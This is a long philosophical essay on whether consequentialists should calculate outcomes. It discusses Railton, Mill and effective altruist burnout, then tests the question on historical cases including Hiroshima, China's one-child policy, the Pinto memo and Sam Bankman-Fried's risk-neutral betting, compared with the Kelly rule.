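Juan, another devoted husband, answers differently: "I love Linda. I even like her." He defends his marriage in general terms only when his friend presses him about needier people. He says the world is better when people can have relationships like his, which they couldn't if they were always asking who needed them most. He adds that people who try to save the world by themselves burn out or lose touch, and that those who keep doing good usually fit it into a life that doesn't make them miserable. But he thinks people can't always put their families first.

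John and Juan cite some of the same benefits of marriage, but John cares for Anne because of those benefits. Juan cares for Linda and thinks about the benefits when he has reason to ask whether his life is defensible.

To explain how this is possible, Railton starts with the pursuit of happiness. Someone who constantly pursues his own happiness may miss its best sources, such as close friendship, because they require him to care about something else. This is often called the paradox of hedonism. Railton gives a similar example of a tennis player so obsessed with winning that he plays badly. A professional advises him to devote himself to the game and think less about his performance. He comes to love playing for its own sake, and he wins more. He hasn't deceived himself, because he knows why he changed his approach and would have changed back if his game had got worse.

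The player still aims to win, but that aim no longer directs his attention on court. Railton uses this to distinguish two kinds of hedonism. Subjective hedonists try, whenever they can, to work out which act will make them happiest and then do it. Objective hedonists hold that people should do whatever will in fact make them happiest, even if that means not thinking about happiness.

He divides consequentialism in the same way. Subjective consequentialists use the theory as a decision procedure, and objective consequentialists use it only as a criterion of rightness. This is close to Bales's distinction, but Railton is concerned with motives as well as methods. His "sophisticated consequentialist" is committed to living the life that does the most good, but not to any particular way of making decisions. He can love his wife for her own sake, as long as he would try to live differently if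 he came to think his life was morally indefensible.

Railton gives everyday examples of people who do better by not thinking about their goal. A timid employee may lose his nerve if he deliberates about asking for a raise. A self-conscious man becomes awkward at parties if he keeps wondering how to behave, and a tightrope walker shouldn't stop to reflect on the value of concentration. But Railton thinks detachment is sometimes useful. An overprotective husband or a parent with a favourite child may need some distance from their feelings to see what others need.

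Juan can even do something he knows is not for the best. He and Linda live in different cities and usually meet every other week. One week she sounds low, so he makes an extra trip, although the fare would have let OXFAM dig a well in a drought-stricken village. Railton stipulates that the well would have done more good, even allowing for Linda's unhappiness and Juan's guilt. By Railton's standard, Juan has acted wrongly. But if Juan were the kind of man who would have stayed at home, he might be less devoted to Linda, and so more cynical and self-centred, and he might do less good over his whole life.

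Suppose, with invented numbers, that Juan faces ten such choices and does 3 units less good each time he visits Linda, for a total loss of 30 units. If a less devoted Juan would do 50 units less good in the rest of his life, Juan should keep the character he has, even though it leads him to act wrongly ten times. As with Hooker's two procedures, the character that produces more right acts isn't always the better one. But Railton only assumes that devotion helps Juan do good elsewhere, and some devoted husbands give nothing to OXFAM.

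### A friend who might leave

Cocking and Oakley (1995) argue in *Indirect consequentialism, friendship, and the problem of alienation* that Railton misidentifies the problem. He removes the general good from Juan's motives but keeps it as a condition on the whole relationship, and they think this condition spoils friendship.

A lawyer might enjoy a colleague's company and never think about her career when they are together, yet still let the friendship go if he stopped being useful to her career. Most people would say that she isn't quite his friend, however warm she feels. Friendship therefore depends on what would make someone leave, as well as on their day-to-day motives.

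Railton can answer that all friendships have conditions. You might drop a friend if you learned that he beat his children, and your affection until then would still have been real. As Railton puts it, "Contingency is not expendability". He is right, but your condition concerns what sort of person your friend is, whereas a consequentialist might have to leave a blameless friend because of a famine on another continent.

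The philosopher Elinor Mason gave a better answer in 1998. She argued that a sophisticated consequentialist has reason to become the sort of person who makes real friends, and such a person doesn't leave a friend whenever leaving would do slightly more good. Only her general disposition to friendship depends on results, not each friendship separately. Railton's Juan already behaves this way when he visits Linda instead of paying for the well.

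Railton says Juan would change his life if he didn't think it "morally defensible", but it is unclear how strict this condition is. If a defensible life has to be the best one available, hardly anyone's life qualifies, and Juan should always be wondering whether to change his. If it only has to be reasonably good, his relationship with Linda is safe, but he no longer seems fully committed to doing the most good. Railton admits in a footnote that nobody will meet the condition perfectly, and that a sophisticated consequentialist can only try.

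Railton is more convincing about motives, because people can love someone for her own sake while believing that their way of life needs a wider defence. Cocking and Oakley are right that this doesn't remove the problem entirely, since Linda's place in Juan's life still depends partly on strangers' needs. Whether that spoils the marriage probably depends on how likely those needs are to take him away from her. A woman may know that her husband, a doctor, would leave for months if an epidemic broke out and feel no less loved, but she would feel differently if he reconsidered every month whether to leave her.

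Chappell offers utilitarians another way to avoid alienation by arguing that total well-being matters only because each person matters. On this view, the hospital visitor can come simply to cheer you up, and that is the correct moral reason for the visit rather than a useful substitute for one. *The Alienation Objection* combines this reply with Railton's because Chappell's doesn't work for hobbies. A tennis match has no well-being of its own, so a utilitarian may still need to forget about the general good to enjoy playing.

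Chappell's visitor is much warmer than Stocker's, but he would have a stronger moral reason to visit a stranger down the corridor who needed cheering up slightly more than you did. You might have hoped that your friendship would strengthen his reason to visit you.

### Mill at twenty

Mill had a breakdown at twenty, and he blamed it partly on how his father and other teachers had trained him to think. In his *Autobiography*, he writes that from the age of fifteen, when he first read Bentham, he wanted to be "a reformer of the world" and identified his own happiness entirely with this aim. In the autumn of 1826, when he was already feeling dull, he asked himself whether he would be happy if all the reforms he wanted came about at once. He realised that he wouldn't, and he "seemed to have nothing left to live for".

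Mill carried on working from habit and gave speeches he could hardly remember afterwards. He explained his condition using the psychology he had learned. His teachers believed that people come to love or hate things by associating them with pleasure or pain, so they had used praise and blame to make him associate pleasure with the good of mankind. But they had also trained him from childhood to analyse everything. Mill concluded that analysis separates ideas that have no natural connection, and that it had worn away the feelings they had tried to give him. He knew that caring about others would make him happy, but knowing this didn't make him care, and he compared himself to a ship with good equipment and a rudder "but no sail".

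About six months later, Mill was reading the memoirs of the French writer Jean-François Marmontel and came to the passage where Marmontel, still a boy, loses his father and promises to be everything to his family. Mill cried, and was relieved that he could still feel something. He had relapses, some months long, but in 1828 he found that Wordsworth's poems gave him a kind of happiness that didn't depend on struggle or on anything being wrong with the world. This mattered to him because he had feared that if reformers succeeded, life would have no pleasures left.

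Mill came out of the crisis convinced that people need to cultivate their feelings as well as their powers of analysis. He also came to believe that people find happiness only by aiming at something else, such as the happiness of others, the improvement of mankind, or an art they pursue for its own sake. "Ask yourself whether you are happy, and you cease to be so", he wrote. He never doubted that happiness was the test of all rules of conduct but, like Railton's tennis player, he changed what he paid attention to in pursuing his goal.

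His theory doesn't quite fit his own case. He recommends the improvement of mankind as an aim that can make people happy, but he was already pursuing that aim when he broke down. The trouble may have been that he had no other source of happiness. If so, the lesson for a utilitarian is to care about several things for their own sake, as Juan does.

Mill's crisis may have had other causes. He described his initial state as one that everybody is occasionally liable to, and thought many others had probably had a similar experience. His friend and biographer Alexander Bain blamed overwork, and Mill had been editing a huge treatise by Bentham at the time. Mill also polished his account. Austin notes in *John Stuart Mill, the Autobiography, and the Paradox of Happiness* that between an 1850s draft and the final version, Mill cut passages that gave emotional colour to his relationship with his father.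 Nor does Mill claim to have been calculating the results of each act. His story is evidence about a young man with a single goal and a habit of analysing his feelings. Many calculating utilitarians would share those traits, but so would many other ambitious people.

### Altruists who burn out and altruists who don't

Some members of the effective altruism movement have described similar trouble. In *Effective Altruism in the Garden of Ends* (2022), Tyler Alterman, who worked in some of the movement's early organisations, describes how an obligation to help others took over his life. He looked for a source of this obligation outside himself and found none. He came to think that he already wanted other people to flourish and was using the obligation as a whip to drive himself toward that goal. He stopped driving himself and began to treat love and dancing as worthwhile in themselves, alongside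 helping. He had ranked them below helping, which he now thought was like saying that people need food more than sleep.

In *Desperation Hamster Wheels* (2021), Nicole Ross wrote that in her first few years in the movement she felt desperate to have an impact and held herself to impossible standards. She worked very hard but thought her desperation led her to achieve less, because she was afraid to take risks and didn't take time to think about the long term. If she is right, her state of mind was a mistake even when judged only by its effect on her impact.

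Julia Wise, whose husband Jeff Kaufman gave the restaurant example, has written about crying over a candy apple he bought her, because the money could have gone to charity. The couple decided to set some money aside for themselves so that she wouldn't have to weigh every purchase against a donation. Whether to have children was a harder question. Larissa MacFarquhar, who profiled them in *Strangers Drowning* (2015), reports that Wise saw a child as the most expensive inessential thing she could have. Wise eventually concluded that giving up the idea would make her too unhappy. They now have three children, and for years they gave away about half their income.

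Giving a lot is therefore compatible with a good life, at least for some people. Wise kept giving but calculated less often. Her budget works like the general policies that let people avoid calculating each small decision, and with it she no longer had to face a question she could never have answered to her own satisfaction. Experiments also suggest that generosity itself doesn't make people miserable. Lara Aknin and colleagues (2020) had 712 students buy a small bag of treats for either themselves or a sick child, and those who bought for the child felt happier immediately afterwards. Buying treats is a much smaller sacrifice than giving up half of one's income, but if helping others caused the trouble, we would expect the opposite result.

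These accounts can show that a certain kind of harm happens and suggest how, but they can't show how common it is. People who left the movement may never have written about why, and people who stay have a reason to present giving as cheerful. People already prone to guilt may also be drawn to a theory that gives them more to feel guilty about. Nurses, clergy and political activists burn out too, and few are consequentialists. To find out whether the theory adds to the harm, researchers would need to follow people from before they adopted it and compare them with others who worked just as hard for different reasons.

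### Looking for the best

Psychologists have more systematic evidence about people who always look for the best option, known as maximisers. Herbert Simon contrasted maximising with "satisficing", or choosing the first option that is good enough. In 2002, Barry Schwartz and colleagues published a 13-item questionnaire to measure how much people maximise. One item asks whether they check other radio stations when they are fairly happy with what they are hearing. Across seven samples, people who scored higher tended to be less happy, less satisfied with life, more depressed and more prone to regret.

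Sheena Iyengar, Rachael Wells and Schwartz (2006) followed students from 11 colleges as they looked for jobs in their final year. Those who scored high on maximising got starting salaries about 20% higher than the others, roughly $44,500 compared with $37,100. But they were less satisfied with the jobs they accepted and felt worse throughout the search. They had also relied more on other people's opinions and thought more about options they didn't have.

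Some of this may be due to the questionnaire. Other items ask whether people find it difficult to shop for a gift or choose a video. Someone who agrees may be anxious or indecisive, and anxious people tend to be less happy whether or not they maximise. Dalia Diab and colleagues (2008) wrote a new scale that focused on wanting the best, and scores on it did not correlate with life satisfaction. Researchers who divided the original scale into parts similarly found that high standards did little or no harm, while difficulty in deciding and endless searching went with lower well-being. Schwartz himself later argued, with Nathan Cheek, that difficulty in deciding should not count as part of maximising.

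No one assigned the students to maximise, either, so those who searched hardest may have been dissatisfied to begin with, or may have wanted more from a job than any employer could offer. Jingjing Ma and Neal Roese (2014) came closer to testing cause and effect. They gave people tasks that put them in the habit of looking for the best, and found that this made them more prone to regret and dissatisfaction with later choices. So searching for the best probably makes people somewhat less content, at least for a while and with ordinary purchases.

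These studies all concern people choosing for themselves, and the obvious advice is to settle for good enough. A graduate who does so loses some salary but may enjoy her job more. A donor who settles for a decent charity may also be happier, but the people a better charity would have helped lose out. She could reasonably keep looking and accept some dissatisfaction, as long as it doesn't leave her too exhausted to go on giving.

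## Revolution, war and population planning

A donor who exhausts herself looking for the best charity harms mainly herself and the people she might have gone on helping. Critics of consequentialism worry more about people who calculate with an army or a government behind them, and they often cite revolutions, wars and population programmes as proof of where such reasoning leads. These examples can mislead, because people who do terrible things on a large scale usually say it was for the best. Before blaming a decision procedure for a disaster, one needs to know three things:

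- whether the people responsible really decided by estimating which option would have the best results
- whether that reasoning changed what they did
- whether a rule they could realistically have followed would have stopped them

People can calculate the outcomes after the event to defend a choice they made from hatred or habit, or calculate them beforehand and do what they would have done anyway. A rule against killing civilians would not have stopped someone who would have found an exception to it.

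The test shows only whether the method was responsible for a decision, so a decision that meets all three conditions may still have been right. The saboteurs' decision to sink the *Hydro* and British officials' decision to delay second vaccine doses both seem to meet them.

### Trotsky and the law of history

Leon Trotsky led the Red Army in the Russian civil war. By 1938 he was in exile in Mexico, and Stalin's prosecutors had accused him of treason. Many Western critics thought Stalin's crimes followed from the Bolshevik belief that the end justifies the means. Trotsky answered these critics in *Their Morals and Ours* (1938), an essay in the Marxist monthly *New International*.

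Trotsky accepted that the end justifies the means. "A means can be justified only by its end", he wrote, but the end needs justifying too. For a Marxist, an end is justified if it increases people's power over nature and abolishes their power over one another. He thought Bentham and Mill held the same view of means, and he mocked the English for admiring it in them while condemning it in the Jesuits. But he denied that any means is permitted, and argued that revolutionaries must not deceive the masses or stage false trials, because workers can't free themselves that way. He also opposed assassinating individual officials in peacetime, because he thought it doesn't work.

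The hardest case for Trotsky to defend was his own 1919 decree, which allowed the Bolsheviks to take hostage the relatives of treacherous army commanders. He said it had led to hardly any executions, and he took full responsibility for it. He added that if the revolution had been less generous from the start, hundreds of thousands of lives would have been saved.

He gave no figures to support this. Some of his best evidence is in *Terrorism and Communism*, which he wrote in 1920 while still in power. After the Bolsheviks took Petrograd, they released a captured general, Krasnov, on his word of honour, and he went on to lead a counter-revolution on the Don. Krasnov's case is a good reason not to release captured generals on their word, but it does little to justify arresting their wives.

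In the 1920 book, Trotsky also defended the Bolshevik terror against the German socialist Karl Kautsky, who had condemned it. Trotsky argued that the choice between prison and execution was "a question of expediency", not of principle. He thought only shooting would deter enemies who expected to regain power, because they wouldn't expect to stay in prison long. He wrote that the revolution "kills individuals, and intimidates thousands". Historians' estimates of how many people the Bolshevik political police executed range from tens of thousands to well over a hundred thousand.

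The American philosopher John Dewey had led the commission that cleared Trotsky of Stalin's charges. In *John Dewey on Their Morals and Ours*, Dewey (1938) agreed with Trotsky that only consequences can justify a means, but objected that Trotsky had not examined them. "End" can mean what an act actually leads to, or what the person has in mind when he acts. The end he has in mind can guide him, as a picture of the finished house guides a builder, but it doesn't justify anything. To justify a means, he has to find out what it is likely to produce and compare it with other means, without deciding the answer in advance.

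Trotsky had instead written that revolutionary morality "deduces a rule for conduct from the laws of the development of society", above all from the class struggle. Dewey compared him to a physician who deduces from a law of biology the only way to restore health and sees no need to study the matter further. Even if class struggle is a law of history, it doesn't follow that it will liberate anyone. People can also carry on a class struggle in many ways, and somebody has to compare their effects. Novack (1965) reports that Trotsky wanted to reply but was too busy with other work.

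If Dewey is right, the Bolsheviks are weak evidence against calculating outcomes. Trotsky did reason about results when he chose between prison and shooting, which probably made the terror harsher. But he had already taken from his doctrine the answer to the larger question of whether violence by his party would free anybody. He said the Red Terror would succeed where the tsar's had failed because terror is useless in the long run against a rising class but works against a doomed one. He could have said the same whatever happened, since he could call any failure temporary.

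A critic of calculation can reply that people calculate this way in real life. Nobody can forecast the results of a revolution without some theory of society, and revolutionaries tend to choose a theory on which they should win. Trotsky was mistakenly confident, like Yudkowsky's sincere young revolutionary, but he also had a philosophy of history to support his confidence.

A rule against taking hostages would have prevented the decree if Trotsky had accepted one. But he thought ruling classes used universal moral rules to keep their subjects obedient, and he noted that governments which forbid killing in peacetime command it in war. In *Moralists and Sycophants Against Marxism* (1939), he argued that applying abstract norms to a civil war would disarm the workers. An injunction has to be in place before people are tempted to break it, and by then the Bolsheviks had spent years learning to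 despise the rule against taking hostages.

### Hiroshima and Nagasaki

American planes dropped atomic bombs on Hiroshima on 6 August 1945 and on Nagasaki three days later. Henry Stimson, who had been Secretary of War, gave the best-known defence in *The Decision to Use the Atomic Bomb* (Stimson, 1947). He wrote that officials had told him to expect over a million American casualties if the United States had to invade Japan and fight to the end. He believed that the shock of the bomb would save many times more lives, American and Japanese, than it would take. He acknowledged that the decision had killed over a hundred thousand Japanese and called it "our least abhorrent choice".

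Historians have argued about the casualty figures ever since. Some of the confusion arises because "casualties" includes the wounded and missing as well as the dead. In mid-June 1945, military planners predicted 193,000 American casualties, including 40,000 deaths. The historian Barton Bernstein drew attention to this estimate, which *Hiroshima Ethics And The Washington Post’s Misleading “Five Myths” Feature* (Ethics Alarms, 2015) quotes from an article it criticizes. According to *What Oppenheimer Misses About the Decision to Drop the Bomb* (Inkstick), Bernstein also found that the planners considered an accurate estimate impossible. President Harry Truman later claimed that the bombs had saved half a million American lives. *Reconsidering Truman’s Claim of ‘Half a Million American Lives’* (Bernstein, 1999) treats this claim as a myth.

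Other writers think the higher figures were taken seriously at the time. Former president Herbert Hoover had warned in a memo that an invasion could kill between 500,000 and a million Americans. According to the Wilson Quarterly's *Hiroshima Revisited*, documents publicised by the military historian D. M. Giangreco show that Truman read the memo and asked his senior advisers to respond to it. Air & Space Forces Magazine adds that wartime estimates usually underestimated the enemy's strength.

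An impartial calculation depends less on the figure for American deaths than one might think from this dispute, because it must also include Japanese deaths, which had far outnumbered American ones in earlier battles, and the chance that Japan would have surrendered before any invasion. The table shows how likely an invasion had to be for the bombs to save lives on balance. It assumes that the two bombs killed 150,000 people, which is within the usual range of estimates, and counts only deaths from the bombing and an invasion.

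| Deaths on both sides in an invasion | Chance of invasion at which the bombs break even |
|---|---|
| 200,000 | 75% |
| 500,000 | 30% |
| 1,000,000 | 15% |

The first landing was not due until November, and the full invasion not until the spring of 1946. An article in The New York Review of Books reported that most experts thought Japan would probably have surrendered before November even without the bombs, an invasion or a Soviet declaration of war. Later historians, including Richard Frank, have used intercepted Japanese messages to argue that Japan was much further from surrender. The table also leaves out people who would have died in the meantime from blockade, firebombing and the fighting in Asia, and any harm from setting a precedent for using nuclear weapons.

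The bombing probably did not result from any such calculation. Some of the best evidence for this is in Stimson's article, where he wrote that from 1941 to 1945 he never heard the president or any other responsible member of the government suggest that the weapon should not be used. A committee he chaired considered giving Japan a detailed warning or a demonstration but rejected both, partly because a dud would have been disastrous and there were few bombs to spare. Officials compared ways of using the bomb but largely took for granted that they would use it.

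Stimson was also writing to answer criticism. History News Network reports that the Truman administration commissioned the article to quiet public concern, and that McGeorge Bundy, the son of Stimson's assistant, wrote most of it. The article's reasoning could still be right, but a defence written in 1947 may not be a reliable record of what people were thinking in 1945.

Wellerstein (2025), in *The Most Awful Responsibility*, argues that Truman never weighed the bomb against an invasion. A review, *Eric Ross on Alex Wellerstein’s The Most Awful Responsibility* (2026), summarizes the argument. Truman inherited a project that was already moving ahead without presidential direction, and his main contribution was not to interfere. He supported Stimson's wish to spare Kyoto, the old capital. But Stimson had exaggerated the contrast between Kyoto and Hiroshima, and Truman seems to have concluded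 that Hiroshima was a military base. The second bomb apparently surprised him. The next day he ordered that no more be dropped without his approval, citing the horror of killing so many people.

On this account, Truman failed to find out what he was approving, a mistake any careful calculation would have corrected. Once he knew, revulsion seems to have stopped him without any need for calculation.

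Anscombe opposed Oxford University's 1956 proposal to give Truman an honorary degree. In her pamphlet *Mr. Truman's Degree* (1956), she argued that choosing to kill the innocent as a means to one's ends "is always murder". By "the innocent" she meant anyone who is neither fighting nor supplying fighters with the means to fight. She was not a pacifist, and she thought an air force could attack a munitions factory as carefully as possible, knowing that some civilians would die, without committing murder. At Hiroshima and Nagasaki, however, killing civilians was part of the plan.

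She conceded that, given the conditions, the bombs had probably saved a huge number of lives. But the Allies had created those conditions by insisting on unconditional surrender, which left them with a choice between invasion and massacre. "Every fool can be as much of a knave as suits him", she wrote, because someone who has foolishly thrown away his better options can justify almost anything by comparing the ones that remain.

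A consequentialist should take this seriously, since a calculation can go wrong by leaving out an option. In a memorandum of 2 July 1945, Stimson advised Truman that allowing Japan to keep its emperor would "substantially add to the chances of acceptance". The Allies left this out of the ultimatum they issued that month, and after the bombings they accepted a surrender that kept the emperor. Nobody knows whether Japan would have surrendered if they had offered this earlier. Anscombe describes Japan as eager to negotiate but does not mention that, according to Stimson, its tentative peace proposals would have let it keep important conquered territory.

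Anscombe's prohibition would have stopped the bombing, but the rule governments had adopted did not. Anscombe recounts that Roosevelt asked the warring powers in 1939 to promise not to attack civilians, and Britain agreed on condition that Germany did the same. By March 1945 American bombers were burning Tokyo, in a raid that Stimson said caused more casualties than Hiroshima. The exception for retaliation, much like Alexander's exception for norms that enemies have broken, had made the rule ineffective within six years. Anscombe wanted a prohibition that didn't depend on what the enemy did. If Stimson was right about the alternatives, obeying it would have led to more deaths than it prevented.

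### Steering a population

China's one-child policy is a better example of policy by calculation, because the mathematics came before the policy. Song Jian worked on missile guidance and was an expert in control theory, the mathematics of steering a system toward a target. At a conference in Helsinki in 1978, he learned of European research that treated population as such a system. The anthropologist Susan Greenhalgh reconstructed what he did next from interviews and documents, most fully in *Just One Child* (2008).

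Song's group described a population by the number of people at each age. Every year the survivors grow a year older, and newborns join them:

births in a year = β × the sum, over all ages, of (people of that age × share who are women × share of childbearing that happens at that age)

Here β is the average number of children a woman has over her life. The group treated it as the variable to control, like the rudder of a missile. They set a target for China of 650 to 700 million people in a century's time, about two-thirds of its 1980 population, based on forecasts of food, water and economic growth. Then they calculated how the population would change under different values of β.

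| Children per woman | Projected population in 2080 |
|---|---|
| 3.0 | 4.26 billion |
| 2.3 | 2.12 billion |
| 2.0 | 1.47 billion |
| 1.5 | 777 million |
| 1.0 | 370 million |

Even a fertility rate of 1.5 children per woman would have missed the target, so the group recommended lowering it to one as quickly as possible, keeping it there for decades and then letting it rise.

The equation is sound, and demographers use similar ones. An engineer can move a rudder directly, but officials could change β only by changing what hundreds of millions of families did. Farmers needed sons to support them in old age, because daughters usually joined their husbands' families and most villages had no pensions. The model left out what officials would do to couples who refused, and what couples who wanted a son would do about a daughter. The target relied on guesses about farming and technology a hundred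 years ahead.

Some of this was foreseeable. Liang Zhongtang, who taught at a provincial party school, argued in December 1979 that couples should be allowed two children, spaced well apart. He warned that a one-child rule would be very hard on peasants and leave too few young people to support the old. Greenhalgh thinks Song's group prevailed partly because the leaders trusted missile scientists. The group could also use powerful computers, while the social scientists who might have checked its work were calculating by hand.

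In September 1980 the Chinese Communist Party published an open letter calling on its members to have only one child. In 1983 alone, by official counts, doctors and health workers carried out about 21 million sterilisations and 14 million abortions. Many of these were coerced. The government later relaxed the policy, and most provinces allowed rural couples a second child if the first was a girl. Many parents used ultrasound and abortion to avoid having daughters. The number of boys born for every 100 girls rose from about 108 in the early 1980s to about 118 in 2010. The policy was not the only cause, since the ratio also rose in South Korea and India.

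Scholars dispute how much the calculation changed events. Greenhalgh argues that it gave leaders what looked like scientific proof that no milder policy would be enough. But the sociologists Martin Whyte, Wang Feng and Cai Yong pointed out in 2015 that China had already turned to coercive birth planning in the early 1970s, and that as much as three-quarters of the fall in fertility since 1970 came before the one-child policy. The senior leader Chen Yun was urging a one-child limit in 1979, before Song had won over the leadership. The model probably made the policy stricter and harder to question, but China might well have adopted some version of the policy without Song.

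Demographers also disagree about what the policy achieved. The government said birth control had prevented 400 million births. Whyte and his colleagues reject that figure and credit economic development with most of the decline after 1980. Daniel Goodkind compared China with other countries and estimated in 2017 that its restrictions had reduced its population by 360 to 520 million, but his estimate covers all restrictions since 1971.

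A rule against forced abortion and sterilisation would have prevented the worst of the harm, and officials could have followed it without forecasting anything. They could still have offered contraception and tried to persuade people to have fewer children. Song's projections had made two children per woman look disastrous, but there is some evidence against this. From 1985 Liang was allowed to try his two-child plan in Yicheng, a rural county in Shanxi province. Between the censuses of 1982 and 2000, its population grew by about 21%, compared with about 25% in the country as a whole. One county can't settle the matter, and Yicheng still had rules about late marriage and the spacing of births.

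China allowed all couples two children from 2016 and three from 2021, and its population began to shrink in 2022. Officials had treated the fertility rate, β, as a variable they could control, but found they couldn't easily raise it.

### The Ford Pinto memo

Perhaps the most famous example of calculation gone wrong in business is a Ford memo from 1973. It compared the benefits and costs of a change that would reduce fires after accidents. The benefits were 180 deaths avoided at $200,000 each, 180 serious burn injuries at $67,000 each and 2,100 burned vehicles at $700 each:

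(180 × $200,000) + (180 × $67,000) + (2,100 × $700) = about $49.5 million

The change would cost $11 for each of 12.5 million vehicles, or about $137 million, so the memo concluded that it was not worthwhile.

The law professor Gary Schwartz found in *The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case* (1991) that most of the usual story about this sum was wrong. In that story, Ford knew that the Pinto's fuel tank could catch fire when another car hit it from behind, did the sum and decided that paying the victims was cheaper than fixing the car. Mark Dowie made the memo famous in *Mother Jones* magazine in 1977. Ford had prepared it for federal regulators, who were considering a standard for fuel leaks when vehicles rolled over. The 12.5 million vehicles were the cars and light trucks that all manufacturers sold in the United States in a year, not just Pintos. The $200,000 was based on the regulators' estimate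 of what a death cost society, not on what Ford expected to pay in court. The Pinto went on sale in 1970, before Ford wrote the memo, so the memo can't explain the car's design.

Schwartz did not clear Ford of everything. In 1981 a California appeal court upheld damages against the company, citing evidence that its managers knew from crash tests that the car was dangerous and put off cheap improvements to save money. If so, they may well have calculated, but they weighed customers' lives against the company's profits, which act-consequentialists would condemn as readily as anyone.

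The memo's result also depends heavily on the value it puts on a life. With the other figures unchanged, the safety change breaks even at about $690,000 per death avoided. American transport regulators now use more than $13 million, or roughly $1.9 million in 1973 prices, which would easily have justified the change. Someone appalled by the memo could therefore object to the figures it used without rejecting its method.

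### The cases nobody remembers

Even accurate stories about disasters can't show how dangerous a method is, because people rarely tell stories about decisions that turned out well. Suppose, with invented numbers, that governments make 900 major decisions by calculating outcomes and 100 by following rules, and that 9 of the calculated decisions and 3 of the rule-based ones end in disaster. A historian who collected all 12 disasters would find that three-quarters of them came from calculated decisions, although the rule-based decisions were three times as likely to end in disaster.

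Such a collection would miss successes like the removal of lead from American petrol. In the early 1980s the Reagan administration considered relaxing the limits on lead. Economists and scientists at the Environmental Protection Agency then found that the benefits of a much stricter limit, including fewer children with lead poisoning, were several times as large as the costs to refiners. In 1985 the agency ordered refiners to cut the lead in leaded petrol by about 90%. The analysis appears to have changed the decision, but hardly anyone mentions it in arguments about consequentialism.

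People can also do great harm by keeping to a rule. In May 1939 the liner *St. Louis* left Hamburg for Havana with 937 passengers, nearly all of them Jews fleeing Germany. Cuba turned most of them away, and the ship sailed close enough to Florida for the passengers to see the lights of Miami. The State Department told them to wait their turn for visas under the immigration quota, which had a waiting list of several years. The ship went back to Europe. Researchers at the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum later traced the passengers and found that 254 had died in the Holocaust.

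Almost any comparison of results would have favoured letting the passengers land, and Hooker's rule to prevent disasters would probably have required it. The officials had an argument for refusing, since other refugees had been waiting longer and an exception might have brought more ships. But as with Stimson's arithmetic, it is hard to be confident that their rule was to blame. Polls at the time showed that most Americans opposed admitting more refugees, so the government might have turned the ship away even without a quota.

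## FTX and the reasoning of Sam Bankman-Fried

Sam Bankman-Fried often said that he tried to maximise expected value, which few of the officials in those cases had ever said. He was a utilitarian and effective altruism's most famous donor, and he argued in interviews that people who want to do good should take enormous risks. He also committed one of the largest frauds in American history, and people still disagree about whether his philosophy contributed much to it.

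### What happened

Bankman-Fried was a student at MIT when the philosopher William MacAskill, one of effective altruism's founders, encouraged him to earn as much as he could and give it away. He started a trading firm, Alameda Research, in 2017 and the cryptocurrency exchange FTX in 2019. He assured FTX's customers that the money they deposited for trading was safe. But many of them were sending it to bank accounts that Alameda controlled, and FTX's software let Alameda run up a debt to the exchange that no other customer was allowed. Alameda spent billions of dollars of customers' money.

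In 2022 cryptocurrency prices fell and Alameda's lenders wanted their loans back. Alameda repaid them with more of the customers' money. That November a news site reported that much of Alameda's wealth consisted of a token that FTX itself had created. Customers rushed to withdraw, FTX couldn't pay them, and on 11 November it filed for bankruptcy. *Appeals court upholds FTX co-founder Sam Bankman-Fried's fraud conviction* (Neumeister, 2026) reports that customers were short by about $8 billion, investors by $1.7 billion and lenders by $1.3 billion.

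A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud and conspiracy in November 2023, and Judge Lewis Kaplan sentenced him to 25 years in prison in March 2024. A federal appeals court upheld the conviction and sentence on 12 June 2026. He has asked the Supreme Court to review the case, but by late October the Court had set no date for deciding whether to hear it, according to EconoTimes' *Bankman-Fried’s $11.02 Billion Forfeiture Stands Apart From FTX Payouts* (2026).

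He has also applied to President Trump for a pardon. McKay (2026), in *Sam Bankman-Fried Wants Out of Prison Right Now, Pretty Please*, reports that the Senate passed, without opposition, a resolution against pardoning him, and that Bankman-Fried calls his bid "an uphill battle". He still says he is innocent and that FTX was a sound business that suffered a run on the bank.

### Betting the world at 51%

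His most quoted remarks on risk come from Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Bankman-Fried on Arbitrage and Altruism* (2022), an interview with the economist Tyler Cowen ten months before FTX collapsed. Cowen asked whether a follower of Bentham should be risk-neutral about social welfare, caring only about expected value and not about how widely the possible outcomes vary. Bankman-Fried said he felt very strongly that they should.

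Cowen then described a game with a 51% chance of creating a second Earth somewhere else and a 49% chance that everything disappears, and asked whether Bankman-Fried would play, and keep playing, double or nothing. Bankman-Fried said he would, on the sole condition that the two Earths could never interact. If they could, people from this one might eventually have settled the other anyway, so creating it might not double the total value. When Cowen objected that he would end up with nothing, Bankman-Fried replied that he might instead end up with something enormously valuable.

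Both men were right about the numbers. Each round multiplies the expected value by 0.51 × 2 = 1.02, but anyone who loses a single round loses everything. If the Earth is worth 1 at the start, the game goes like this:

| Rounds played | Chance that anything is left | Value if every round is won | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 2 | 1.02 |
| 5 | 3.5% | 32 | 1.10 |
| 10 | 0.12% | 1,024 | 1.22 |
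| 20 | 0.00014% | 1,048,576 | 1.49 |

After ten rounds, the expected value is 22% higher than at the start, and the chance that anyone is still alive is about 1 in 840. All the expected value comes from that outcome, in which there are 1,024 Earths.

The game is also a problem for someone who cares only about expected value. Each new round raises it by 2%, so there is never a best time to stop. But if he accepts every round, he is certain to lose everything eventually, so making the best choice each time can amount to following a plan that nobody would choose.

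### The Kelly rule

Professional gamblers and investors often use a more cautious rule, which the physicist John Kelly published in 1956. For a bet that either doubles the stake or loses it, the Kelly rule is to stake a share of one's wealth equal to the chance of winning minus the chance of losing. With a 51% chance of winning, the stake is 2% of one's wealth. Here is how the two methods compare over ten rounds, with a starting wealth of 1.

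| | Stake everything | Stake 2% each time |
|---|---|---|
| Average result | 1.22 | 1.004 |
| Best possible result | 1,024 | 1.22 |
| Worst possible result | 0 | 0.82 |
| Chance of ending with nothing | 99.88% | 0% |

The average result is higher for the person who stakes everything, so the Kelly rule doesn't maximise expected wealth. It maximises the expected logarithm of wealth. If f is the share staked, the two quantities for one round are

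expected wealth = 0.51 × (1 + f) + 0.49 × (1 − f) = 1 + 0.02f

expected log of wealth = 0.51 × log(1 + f) + 0.49 × log(1 − f)

The first keeps rising until f is 1, when the whole fortune is at stake. The second is highest when f is 0.02.

The two methods differ over whether value rises in proportion to wealth. If it does, a second billion dollars is worth as much as the first, and staking everything is best. On a logarithmic scale, each doubling is worth the same, so going from one billion dollars to two adds only as much value as going from one dollar to two, and losing everything is infinitely bad. A person could maximise expected value on either scale.

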